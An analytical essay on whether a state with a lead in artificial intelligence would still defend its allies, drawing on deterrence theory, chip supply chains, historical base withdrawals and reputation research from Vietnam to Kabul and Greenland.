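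Official statements of interest don't belong in any of these rows, because a patron will call an ally vital whether it intends to keep its promise or hopes never to have to decide. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defence line in Asia that left out South Korea, but the United States went to war when North Korea invaded that June. In January 1973 Richard Nixon privately promised South Vietnam's president that America would respond "with full force" if North Vietnam broke the peace agreement, but the United States didn't fight when North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975.

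Even a sincere statement may not convince the adversary. According to Fearon, Germany's chancellor suspected in July 1914 that British support for Russia might be a bluff, and until Britain declared war, German leaders doubted that it would fight. Fearon argues that a threat is informative only if backing down would hurt the leader who made it, for example by angering voters. Kennedy's speech on Berlin was better evidence than most statements because he also called up reservists and asked for money. Defense Priorities argues that American commitments already exceed American interests and that the United States should reduce them. A president who agreed might suffer little political harm at home for breaking a promise his predecessors had made.

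### Why interests matter more as the lead grows

If an AI lead made the patron safer, the ally would have less reason to worry about the risk of nuclear war and more reason to worry about the patron's will. To see this with the earlier numbers, suppose the ally doesn't know whether the chance of nuclear war is 3 or 6 percent.

| Patron's position | V needed if the risk is 3% | V needed if the risk is 6% |
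|---|---|---|
| No lead (C = 1, L = 100) | 4 | 7 |
| Damage-limiting lead (C = 0.5, L = 20) | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Disarming lead (C = 0.5, L = 1) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

If the patron has no lead, misjudging the risk could change the ally's conclusion about whether the patron would defend it. With a lead large enough to disarm the adversary, such a mistake hardly matters, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about V. That doesn't mean the patron is more likely to abandon the ally, because a much smaller V is now enough to justify defending it.

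None of the crisis studies tested this inference from the formula, because none observed a patron that AI had made safe. But it fits an observation in Robert Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* that judging how much a threat would hurt is generally easier than judging whether a state would carry it out. An AI lead would do more to settle how much a patron could hurt an opponent than whether it would act. The calculation also assumes that V stays fixed as L falls, but the AI that protected the patron might change what it needs allies for.

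## Would an AI leader still need its allies?

An AI lead could reduce V by replacing what the patron now gets from its allies. In the earlier example, V had to drop from 5 to 1.3 before a damage-limiting lead stopped making the patron more willing to take risks. An ally can judge whether such a large drop is plausible by listing what it supplies and asking whether machines could supply it instead.

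Such a list leaves out part of V, because even an ally that supplied nothing might be worth defending if taking it would strengthen the adversary. The United States might stop needing the Dutch army, for example, but it would still not want Russia to control the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines.

Very little has been published on whether AI would lead a patron to drop its guarantees. The closest is *Rogue Superpower* (2021), a reprint of a 2020 essay by the political scientist Michael Beckley. He argues that automation, together with ageing populations abroad, will make the United States stronger and less dependent on its partners. Most other writing on AI and alliances is about chips and trade, so any estimate of V under an AI lead is largely inference.

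### Bases, soldiers and shipyards

A base adds to V only if the patron can use it for something besides defending the host country. The American air base at Ramstein in Germany supports operations in the Middle East and Africa, and the one at Kadena, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is about 650 kilometres from Taiwan. American bases in Poland mostly help to defend Poland and its neighbours. If the United States stopped defending those countries, it would have little use for the bases in Poland.

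Beckley expects the United States to place armed drones and missiles in likely war zones in advance, as "high-tech minefields". For the price of one aircraft carrier, he writes, it could buy 6,500 stealth drones or 8,500 loitering cruise missiles. These weapons would reduce the need for allied soldiers, but they have to be based somewhere, and the cheapest drones have short ranges. Guam, the nearest large base on American soil, is about four times as far from Taiwan as Japan's Okinawa is. The United States might therefore value Japan's land more, even as it relied less on Japan's army.

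Soldiers are probably the easiest allied contribution to replace. Nearly a third of the coalition troops who died in Afghanistan were not American, and a president who could send machines would need fewer allied soldiers. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, suggests that AI could replace enough personnel to let the United States shrink its armed forces.

The need for allies' sensors is harder to judge. To follow Russian missile submarines, the United States would probably want equipment in Norwegian waters, close to the submarines' home ports, so an ally could help create the lead that made the United States safer. Satellites could replace some sites on land. Pine Gap, a joint base in central Australia, receives data from American spy satellites, but satellites are getting better at passing data to one another and down to American soil. AI could also do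 the work of many allied analysts and translators, but it could not replace an ally's human agents. British or Japanese intercepts might become more valuable if a program could study ten times as many of them.

The United States also needs its allies' factories. Shipyards in China, South Korea and Japan build more than 90 percent of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, and American yards build about 0.1 percent. Beckley expects automation to bring manufacturing home, but the United States would first have to build the automated yards. In 2025 South Korea promised to invest $150 billion in American shipbuilding, which would make the United States less dependent on South Korea if the investment succeeds.

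### Chips and the machines that make them

American companies design most of the best AI chips but make few of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them using Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and combines them with memory that comes mainly from South Korea. The shares below are approximate and come from company statements and market researchers.

| Input | Main source | Share of world supply | Production in the United States |
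|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI processors | Taiwan | Nearly all | TSMC opened an Arizona plant in late 2024 and plans a more advanced one for 2027 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | Netherlands | 100% | None, though the Dutch maker, ASML, builds their light sources in San Diego |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | South Korea | About 80% in 2025 | Micron plans to open an Idaho memory plant in 2027, and SK Hynix a packaging plant in Indiana in 2028 |
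| Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits | Japan | About 90% | A few small plants |

Lonergan and Jensen add Germany to the list of countries whose expertise the United States cannot easily bring home. They also note that China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium and processes 90 percent of its rare earths, both of which the AI industry needs. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell, argues that the United States is no longer the only power that can cut others off from essential technology. That makes an ally with its own mines or refineries, such as Australia, more useful.

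Chip production is moving to the United States slowly. TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020 and began full production there about four and a half years later. In late 2025 it still had to send AI processors from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to their memory. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group projected in 2024 that America's share of capacity to make the most advanced chips would rise from zero in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032, while Taiwan's would fall from 69 to 47 percent. In January 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice-premier called impossible.

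If the projection is about right, the United States will depend on Taiwanese chips well into the 2030s. If it gained an AI lead before that dependence ended, the allies whose factories sustained the lead would become more valuable to it.

AI might speed up the move by running automated factories or finding substitutes for scarce materials. Pruet and colleagues cite a precedent from the early twentieth century, when German chemists learned to make ammonia from the air and Germany needed less natural saltpetre for explosives. They argue that this kind of independence can slowly destabilise alliances. But the saltpetre came mostly from Chile, which was a supplier and not an ally, so the example is better evidence that a supplier can lose its bargaining power than that a patron will drop a guarantee.

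Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, thinks countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea have leverage while the United States needs their help against China. Once the United States had superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it might be able to dominate without them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that the less a leading AI project relies on outsiders, the more powerful it will be compared with the rest of the world.

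CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think tank report on competition between the United States and China, is more cautious. It argues that even AI as capable as people would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would have to find valuable tasks that AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. A superintelligent system would also need chips to run on while it designed factories to replace Taiwan's.

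### Power, customers and export controls

The United States has less need for foreign data centre sites. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country already had about three quarters of the world's known AI computing power. American companies are building a huge complex in the United Arab Emirates, which has money and energy but no defence treaty with the United States, so hosting data centres does not by itself bring a security guarantee.

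Customers are a similar case. American companies sell to Switzerland and India, which the United States has not promised to defend, so an ally's market adds to V only if the adversary would close it after conquering the ally. How much that would matter depends on how the AI lead develops. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that people who want to concentrate on frontier research assume that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. A patron whose lead was growing by itself could do without some customers. If rivals could copy its models within months, it would want as many countries as possible to use its systems instead of China's.

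An ally that loses its economic importance also loses bargaining power. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argue in their Kritik Bakış essay, *The End of the Long American Century*, that the less dependent side in an unequal trading relationship has more power. AI could put the United States in that position more often. But Forethought suggests that most of the factories, workers and expertise that AI needs to create wealth are outside the United States, so other countries might keep much of the gain.

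Allies' most useful diplomatic support may be helping the patron hold back its adversary. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. If they had refused, China could have bought from them much of what American companies were no longer allowed to sell. The patron will need this help until China can make the machines itself.

### Does the chip industry protect Taiwan?

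Many Taiwanese hope that their chip industry protects them. The journalist Craig Addison popularised this idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. The idea is that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too. The second claim is a useful test of whether needing a partner's goods leads a patron to defend it, because the United States has had no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan since 1980.

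China had reasons to threaten Taiwan, and the United States had reasons to protect it, long before either wanted its chips. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan during the first crisis and sent warships during the second. The chipmaker TSMC was not founded until 1987.

American export controls have also weakened the first part of the argument. Since 2022 they have limited China's access to the best AI chips, so China would lose less than before if a war stopped their production. The United States would lose more, and a Chinese government that feared an American AI lead might see that as a benefit.

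Dependence on chips also gives a president a better reason to prevent a war than to join one. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Once the factories had stopped, fighting for Taiwan would not quickly restart them. A president who only wanted to keep them out of Chinese hands could destroy them instead. Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States would never let China take the factories intact.

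Taiwan's location may matter more than its chips. Beckley (2025), in *A Free World That Works*, argues that China could use the island's eastern ports and airfields, and sensors along its coast, to threaten American and allied ships across the region. He also cites Jonathan Caverley, who thinks such claims exaggerate Taiwan's military importance. The 2025 American *National Security Strategy* says that Taiwan deserves attention partly for its chips but mostly for its location. If officials believe this, V would persist even as more chip plants open in Arizona.

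The chip industry probably makes Taiwan more important to the United States, but less reliably than the word "shield" suggests. Taiwan's government seems to understand the danger of losing this advantage, since it tries to keep TSMC's newest technology at home.

### When long-range missiles replaced overseas bases

Longer-range missiles once made the United States less dependent on its allies' territory. In the 1950s, much of its nuclear force consisted of B-47 bombers, which needed overseas bases or refuelling in the air to reach the Soviet Union. It also put 60 Thor missiles in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey, because these missiles had a range of only about 2,400 kilometres. By the early 1960s, it had missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from Montana or from submarines, so it no longer needed most of these sites.

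The Jupiters were poor weapons even before then, because they stood above ground and took a long time to prepare for launch. American officials had considered withdrawing them before Kennedy secretly promised to do so during the Cuban crisis. The Turkish government had resisted the idea, partly because it saw the missiles as evidence of America's commitment.

| Host | What the United States removed | The commitment afterwards |
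|---|---|---|
| Britain | Thor missiles in 1963, and most nuclear bombers by the mid-1960s | NATO guarantee continued |
| Italy and Turkey | Jupiter missiles in 1963 | NATO guarantee continued |
| Morocco | Bombers in 1963, at Morocco's request | The United States had never promised to defend it |
| Taiwan | The last American troops in 1979 | Defence treaty ended on 1 January 1980 |
| Philippines | Air and naval forces in 1991 and 1992, after its senate rejected a new lease | 1951 defence treaty continued |

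The NATO guarantees survived mainly because the United States had other reasons for them. The Soviet army was still in East Germany, and Washington still did not want Moscow to control western Europe's industry. The new technology also created a need for bases abroad. Early submarine missiles had to be fired from fairly close to the Soviet Union, so the US Navy opened submarine bases in Scotland and Spain. It withdrew the submarines from Spain in 1979, once it had longer-range missiles. Spain joined NATO three years later, so America's formal commitment to it grew after the submarines had left.

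Being useful to a patron has never guaranteed an ally protection. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson warned Turkey that its NATO allies might not be obliged to defend it if it provoked a Soviet attack by invading Cyprus. The United States had air bases and listening posts in Turkey at the time.

Taiwan is the clearest case of a lost guarantee. The United States ended the treaty because it wanted better relations with Beijing, partly to put pressure on the Soviet Union, and not because a weapon had made the island useless. A patron with a decisive AI lead might have less reason to make such a trade, because it would also have less need for the new partner.

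The collapse of the Soviet Union was a harder test. It removed NATO's original purpose, and the United States cut its forces in Europe from about 300,000 to about 100,000. But the alliance grew from 16 members to 32. One explanation is that promises to defend countries such as Poland looked very easy to keep while Russia was weak. The record suggests that patrons seldom cancel guarantees that are easy to keep, but it is much weaker evidence about guarantees that have become hard to keep.

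### Why a dominant patron might leave

A patron that could protect itself and make whatever it needed might see no benefit in its commitments, which would require it to pay for forces abroad and perhaps to fight for countries that could do little for it in return. *Rogue Superpower* predicts that most American alliances could become "dead letters". The United States might keep Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain as regular partners. It would arm the Baltic states, the Gulf monarchies and Taiwan but no longer plan to defend them, and its commitments to the rest of NATO and to South Korea would be open to negotiation.

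Lonergan and Jensen recommend something similar. They want the United States to adopt restraint, a strategy of avoiding military commitments that its own safety does not require. On this view, a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is big enough to endanger the country. They would replace some traditional alliances with looser economic partnerships that bring in chips, minerals and investment. A country such as Estonia, which supplies little of these, would have reason to worry.

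By 2025, Beckley thought his forecast was coming true, and in *The Age of American Unilateralism* he cited Donald Trump's tariffs, cuts to foreign aid and proposal to take Greenland. These actions are evidence of how an American government can treat its partners, but AI did not cause them, so they don't show that an AI lead would have the same effect.

### Why it might stay

The drones Beckley describes are a good argument against his forecast. If a few thousand cheap machines could stop an invasion of Estonia, C would fall along with V. Even a patron that put V at only 0.4 might fight if C were 0.2 and the nuclear risk were small enough. Beckley thinks the United States might instead arm the Baltic states and let them do the fighting. That might be enough against a conventional invasion, but it would not protect Estonia from a Russian nuclear threat.

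A leader would also want to keep rich countries out of its rival's control. Beckley recommended this in 2025, proposing a smaller coalition to contain China and Russia, backed by American nuclear deterrence. It would protect only countries that contribute enough. This doesn't contradict his forecast of what the United States would probably do, because he was describing what it should do. His argument for containment would still apply to a patron with an AI lead, unless the lead were so large that even a rival in control of Europe or Japan could not catch up. A patron unsure whether its lead would last would have another reason to keep its allies, because it might need them again.

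Values, habit and domestic politics may hold a commitment in place too. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of Congress or two thirds of the Senate, but a president could stay in NATO and still decide not to fight. Public support is also uncertain. *Rogue Superpower* reports surveys in which more than 60 percent of Americans wanted the country just to look after itself, and roughly half opposed sending troops to defend allies under attack. The Stimson Center's *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World* adds that many younger Americans, who grew up with the failures in Iraq and Afghanistan, doubt that their country can do much good abroad. Habits formed in the Cold War may therefore weaken whether or not AI advances.

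To see how these arguments combine, suppose V was 5 before the lead, using invented numbers, with 2 from military help, 1 from chips, 1 from keeping the ally out of the adversary's control, and 1 from reputation and attachment. Suppose AI then replaced four fifths of the military help, and new American plants replaced four fifths of the chips.

| Patron's position | V | C | L | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
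| No AI lead | 5 | 1 | 100 | 4% |
| Conventional lead, chips still from the ally | 3.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.9% |
| Conventional lead, chips mostly from home | 2.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.1% |
| Damage-limiting lead, chips mostly from home | 2.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 10.5% |

On these numbers, the ally should worry most about a patron that can do without it but is still exposed to nuclear attack. A patron could reach that position early, because drones and software may replace allied soldiers long before anyone can find Russia's submarines. If the patron ever gained a damage-limiting lead, that would more than make up for the fall in V.

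### Signs that the need is falling

Base closures are the most visible sign that a patron needs an ally less, but they are easy to misread. Leaving Ramstein or Kadena, which the United States uses for other regions, would suggest that its need had fallen more than leaving a base in Poland would. The host may also have wanted the closure, as when Morocco and the Philippines asked American forces to go. A closure is stronger evidence if the patron has already built a replacement, such as satellites that no longer need a ground station in the host country.

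For chips, the number of new American factories matters less than whether they could run without foreign supplies. An ally could ask how many AI processors the United States could make, package and supply with memory in a year without deliveries from Asia. A plant in Arizona that still sent its chips to Taiwan for packaging would add little to that number. The ally could also watch American stockpiles of foreign chemicals and spare parts, which would let the United States do without its suppliers for a while before it could replace them.

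The reasons a strategy document gives for a commitment may reveal more than the promise itself. The *2026 National Defense Strategy* limits American help to Europe mainly on the ground that Europeans are rich enough to defend themselves, which has little to do with AI. If a later strategy stopped mentioning Taiwan's chips, the United States might just have found another supplier. Taiwan would have more reason to worry if the strategy also stopped mentioning the island's location.

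## What abandoning one partner tells the others

An ally can judge how firmly its patron would stand by it by watching how the patron treats others. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1965 that if the United States were driven out of Vietnam, no nation could have the same confidence in American promises again. South Vietnam fell in April 1975. That year Thailand asked American forces to leave, and both Thailand and the Philippines opened relations with China. But according to Good Authority, a political science website, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel found that European allies had largely welcomed the American exit because they hoped Washington would now spend more money and attention on defending them.

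Even the Asian reaction is hard to interpret, because both governments had reasons to change course whatever they thought of American promises. Thailand had victorious communist armies next door, and the United States was itself courting China.

### Do adversaries remember?

Thomas Schelling turned Johnson's worry into a theory. He thought a state's commitments were interdependent, so if the United States gave way to the Soviet Union in one place, Moscow would expect it to give way elsewhere. He wrote in 1966 that the United States had lost 30,000 lives in Korea to save face, not to save South Korea for the South Koreans, and that the loss was worth it. On this view, reputation could make up enough of V to justify defending an ally that had little else to offer.

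In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer (1996) studied three crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. He draws on psychology to argue that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they like by circumstances. An adversary likes to see its opponent back down, so it attributes this to circumstances and doesn't assume that the opponent will back down next time. On Mercer's theory, a patron can earn a bad reputation with its allies but not a good one. An ally likes to see its patron stand firm, so it attributes that to circumstances too, but an ally that sees its patron desert someone may well blame the patron's character.

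The political scientist Daryl Press looked for Schelling's effect in private government records for his 2001 dissertation, *What causes credibility?*. He examined American and British discussions of the Soviet Union from 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats over Berlin and then backed down, but its credibility with American and British officials grew because its power was growing. Press found much the same in 1930s Germany, where leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured those countries and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. He calls this reasoning the "current calculus", in which an adversary judges the opponent's present power and interests and pays little attention to its record.

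German leaders gave the past some weight. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that the enemies he had seen at Munich were little worms.

Mercer and Press both found that leaders worry about their reputations anyway. Appel (2013), in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, quotes Mercer on Dean Acheson, who was certain in 1950 that American credibility depended on defending South Korea. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* quotes Press's observation that leaders who ignore an enemy's past actions still assume the enemy will judge them by their own past actions. Even if they are wrong to worry, an ally can benefit, because a president who thinks his reputation is at stake will count it in V, and he decides whether to fight.

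### What happened to states that backed down

Press may have looked too late, because by the time a crisis begins, leaders may already have used an opponent's record to judge how much it cares and have no reason to mention it again. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, illustrate this with the Falkland Islands. Argentina's foreign minister concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force over its colonies, and in 1982 Argentina invaded. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find Argentine officials saying that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight, but not why they thought so.

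Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked at how often states faced new challenges, using a list of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. They counted a country as having a bad record if it gave in without using force, and they reduced the weight of that record over ten years.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Gave in last year, against not at all for ten years | More than twice as high |
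| The same, leaving out the state it gave in to | About 60 percent higher |
| Gave in over territory last year, new challenge also over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| Gave in over something else, new challenge over territory | No clear difference |
| No victory for ten years, against fought and won last year | 50 percent higher |

The 60 percent figure matters most to an ally because it suggests that adversaries learn from disputes they took no part in. The territory figures suggest they learn far more when the new dispute resembles the old one. A change of leader made no clear difference, so an ally can't assume the next president will start afresh.

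These are increases in a small risk. If an adversary had a 1 in 200 chance of starting a dispute in a given year, doubling it would make it 1 in 100. Some of the increase may come from weaknesses that the statistical controls missed, since a country in decline is likely both to give in and to attract challengers. The data cover states giving in to other states in their own disputes, so they would exclude the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, where the enemy was an insurgency. They also don't measure what allies believed.

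A patron that has just backed down may also try to repair its reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mention the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodia seized in May 1975, two weeks after the fall of Saigon. President Ford responded with force, partly to show that defeat in Vietnam had not made the United States timid. The next ally in trouble might therefore get more help than usual.

### A patron can be too loyal

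All these theories assume that allies want to see their patron stand by its other partners. Henry (2020), in *What Allies Want*, argues that they often don't. In his view, an ally wants a reliable patron, meaning one whose interests match the ally's. A patron can be unreliable because it is too timid and might abandon the ally, or too aggressive and might drag the ally into an unwanted war.

Henry's main evidence comes from the Taiwan Strait. In September 1954 China began shelling Quemoy, a small island near its coast that Taiwan's government held. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, thought a retreat would have disastrous consequences in Korea, Japan and the Philippines. He also told Britain's foreign secretary that stopping an all-out attack might take atomic bombs. Henry used the archives to trace how seven allies reacted. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand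 feared a war and wanted the United States to hold back. Only South Korea and the Philippines wanted it to stand firm, and South Korea seems to have hoped for a wider war that would let it attack the North. Britain and New Zealand worked on a ceasefire resolution at the United Nations, partly to restrain Washington. Eisenhower eventually tried to persuade Taiwan's government to leave the islands, as most of his allies had wanted from the start.

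Henry calls this a hard test for his theory because American officials were so worried about their prestige. But it was easy in another respect, because the islands mattered little to Britain or Japan and the United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan itself during the crisis. The allies saw it give up something minor while strengthening its main commitment. Henry accepts that in a war over Taiwan today, Japan might want firmness while other allies might prefer that the United States stay out.

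If he is right, an ally should ask whether it wanted the patron to fight for the other partner. If it did, its interests differ from the patron's in a way that could matter again. If it was relieved that the patron stayed out, it has learned that the two of them see the risks the same way.

### After Kabul

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan let researchers measure such reactions soon after they occurred. Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August 2021. RAND's *Afghanistan Withdrawal Says Little About U.S. Commitments Elsewhere* (2021) quotes China's Global Times as saying that American credibility had suffered "a heavy blow". Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* reports that Chinese state media also told Taiwan that American troops would not come to its aid in a war. Such articles are evidence of what Beijing wanted Taiwan to believe, since Chinese officials had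 good reason to publish them whether or not they believed them.

Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, compared people Gallup happened to interview in the 30 days before Kabul fell with people it interviewed in the 30 days after, 17,258 in total across 24 countries. Approval of American leadership fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, about a third of what it had gained when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump in January 2021. Approval of Russia and China did not rise. But Gallup asked whether people approved of American leaders' performance, and someone could think the evacuation a disgrace and still believe the United States would defend Lithuania. Only three of the countries were in NATO, and the sample did not include Japan, South Korea or Germany.

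In early 2022, D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko ran survey experiments in the United States, South Korea and China for their study *Remember Kabul?*. They reminded some respondents of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan and then asked whether the United States would defend South Korea. According to Good Authority's summary, Americans tended to think the withdrawal would hurt their country's credibility in East Asia, but the reminder did not lower confidence in the American commitment among South Koreans or Chinese. Their confidence rose when the reminder came with the suggestion that the United States could now move forces to East Asia.

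The result fits what Krebs and Spindel found about Vietnam, but the method has a weakness. The survey took place a few months after the news from Kabul. If that news had already lowered South Koreans' opinion of American promises, it would have done so even among those who got no reminder, and the two groups' answers would not differ.

Both studies also measured public opinion, not the views of the leaders who order invasions and negotiate treaties. Senator Roger Wicker has claimed that the withdrawal made Vladimir Putin confident enough to attack Ukraine. This is possible, but Russia had already massed troops on Ukraine's border in the spring of 2021, before Kabul fell. Press could test his theory on the 1930s because he could read what German leaders told one another, but nobody outside Moscow can read what Russian leaders told one another before the 2022 invasion.

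### Ukraine and Greenland

The United States never promised to fight for Ukraine. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, signed as Ukraine was giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, Washington promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Biden sent Ukraine weapons but ruled out sending troops. In March 2025 Trump cut off arms and intelligence for about a week to push Kyiv towards a ceasefire. Van Hooft writes that the Trump administration ended its aid to Ukraine that year, although it continued to sell weapons that European governments paid for.

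This case is more relevant to Poland or Estonia than Afghanistan was. It involves the same adversary, the same region and a dispute over territory, the type of dispute in which Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found the largest effect. But Poland and Estonia have a treaty with the United States, and American presidents said for years that the treaty set them apart.

Greenland belongs to Denmark, which does have a treaty with the United States. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire the island. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said that an American attack on a NATO member would end the alliance. Later that month Trump said he would not use force and dropped the tariffs. He had not abandoned Denmark to an adversary, so the episode gives little direct evidence of whether he would fight Russia. But it suggests that he put a low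 value on Denmark's trust, and perhaps on the alliance itself.

Polls show that many people in allied countries distrust the United States, but the timing of the polls makes it hard to attribute that distrust to either the cuts in aid to Ukraine or the Greenland dispute. In November 2025, after the aid cuts but before the worst of the Greenland dispute, the European Council on Foreign Relations found that only about 16 percent of people in the EU countries it surveyed considered the United States an ally. In South Korea, the Asan Institute found in the spring of 2025 that about 76 percent wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons. Support was nearly as high before Trump's second term, at 71 percent in a Chicago Council survey from December 2021.

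Decisions by allied governments are better evidence, because they cost money. After winning Germany's election in February 2025, Friedrich Merz said that Europe should become independent of the United States. In March, Germany changed its constitution so that it could borrow heavily for defence. But Merz said this before Trump cut off Ukraine's arms, and Germany would have wanted a larger army anyway with Russia at war nearby.

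Denmark was angry, but its actions were mixed. In September 2025 it chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, citing price and delivery times, but in October it ordered 16 more American F-35 fighters. In December its military intelligence service warned that the United States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies. Van Hooft notes that Poland has repeatedly asked to take part in NATO's nuclear sharing. Henry found the same pattern in 1954, when worried allies bargained with Washington before they thought of leaving.

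Van Hooft believes that the threat to Greenland damaged American credibility. He may well be right, but in the same months the United States went to war with Iran without telling its allies, scolded them for not sending ships and threatened to leave NATO. Doubts about American credibility had already been growing for a decade as American strategy turned towards China. Nobody can say how much of Europe's new interest in French and British nuclear protection comes from the Greenland threat.

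The evidence about Russia is weaker still. More Russian drones and missiles have crossed into Poland since 2025, as Schelling would have predicted, but some crossed in 2022 and 2023, when American aid was at its height.

### Why did the patron do it?

The studies agree more than their authors suggest. In Press's account, adversaries judge a state's interests, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think past conduct is one way to learn about those interests. In Henry's account, allies study the patron's conduct for the same purpose. An allied government should therefore ask why the patron dropped a partner and whether the same reason applies to its own case.

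| Likely reason | Possible case | Who should worry |
|---|---|---|
| The partner could not hold its own territory | Afghanistan, 2021 | Governments that need foreign troops to survive |
| The patron had made no promise to fight | Ukraine, 2022 | Partners without a treaty, such as Taiwan |
| It wanted better relations with the adversary | Taiwan, 1979 | Every ally that faces the same adversary |
| It needed its forces elsewhere | American troop cuts in Europe | Allies in regions that matter less to it |
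| It no longer needed partners | No clear case yet | All of them |

A patron's treatment of one partner may have several explanations. Trump's treatment of Ukraine could reflect the lack of a treaty, a wish for a deal with Moscow or a belief that Europeans should pay for their own region's defense. Estonia has a treaty through NATO, so the first explanation need not worry it, but a wish for a deal with Moscow could put it at risk too.

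Some invented numbers show how much the patron's reason for leaving matters. Suppose an ally is 80 percent sure that its patron is committed to it rather than indifferent. The patron then drops a partner that was collapsing. If a committed patron would do that with a probability of 80 percent and an indifferent one with a probability of 90 percent, the ally's confidence should fall only to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.18), or 78 percent. Now suppose the partner was strong and useful, and the patron left because it no longer needed partners. If a committed patron would do that with a probability of only 10 percent, and an indifferent one still with 90 percent, the ally's confidence should fall to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31 percent.

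### If an AI leader drops a partner

No patron has yet abandoned a partner because of an AI lead, so applying this test to such a case is an inference. If a patron with an AI lead withdrew from a country whose army had collapsed, its other allies would learn little, as with Afghanistan. If it withdrew because machines had replaced the partner's soldiers and bases, every ally that supplied soldiers and bases should lower its estimate of V, including allies the patron had not mentioned.

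Allies would also take less comfort from the forces that a withdrawal frees up. South Koreans could take comfort from the withdrawal from Afghanistan because American troops and ships are scarce, and those that leave one region can go to another. A patron with plenty of cheap drones would have less need to choose between regions. If it left a partner anyway, scarcity would be a poor explanation, and the other allies would have to consider that it hadn't cared enough to stay.

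Such a patron might also care less about its reputation. War on the Rocks reports research finding that states that keep their alliance promises attract more partners and get better terms, but a patron that wants no partners gains little from that. In the earlier example, a conventional lead that replaced most of the ally's military help left V at 3.4 and tolerable risk at 2.9 percent. Reputation and attachment made up 1 of that 3.4. If half of that 1 was concern for what other allies think, and the patron stopped caring, V would fall to 2.9 and tolerable risk to 2.4 percent, a modest change but one that would affect every ally at once.

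Adversaries might react less than allies. If Press is right, they would look mainly at the patron's power, which the AI lead would have increased. They might still hesitate to attack anyone the patron seemed to value, but both they and the patron's remaining allies would have to guess who that was.

A patron that no longer needs partners is unlikely to admit it, and it can nearly always find a fault in the one it is leaving, such as low defence spending or a corrupt government. An ally should check whether other partners with the same fault have kept their guarantees, and whether the patron replaced what the abandoned partner supplied before it complained about the fault. A single withdrawal will usually leave the patron's motive in doubt. But if the patron dropped three very different partners within a few years, each for a different stated reason, the remaining allies should suspect that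 the real reason was the same each time.

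## How exposed the ally itself becomes

An ally that is quite sure its patron would fight for it may still be worse off for having the guarantee. The patron's AI lead could give an adversary new reasons to attack the ally, even if the adversary had no interest in the ally's territory.

### From fear in Beijing to a target in Japan

Suppose China believes, rightly or wrongly, that American AI can pick out its missile trucks in satellite images and follow its submarines. In a crisis, it would probably disperse the trucks early, allow less time for checking a warning and perhaps let local commanders fire. It would also plan to destroy the radars and satellite stations that supply the AI with data, and the airfields and ports from which an attack might come.

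Many of these sites are in Japan. China has far more missiles that can reach Japan than can reach California, and it might expect a conventional strike on a radar in Japan to provoke a milder response than a strike on one in Alaska. China would also have to act early, because destroying the radar would do little good once the American attack was over. Japan could therefore be attacked first in a crisis that began over Taiwan.

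The adversary might also attack by mistake. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike force, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear systems. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has a reason to automate its warning system and perhaps even its retaliation. But warning software has to be trained on simulated nuclear attacks because there are no records of real ones to use, and its operators may trust it too much. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a computer's warning of American missiles, but a more frightened government might automate so much that nobody could overrule the computer.

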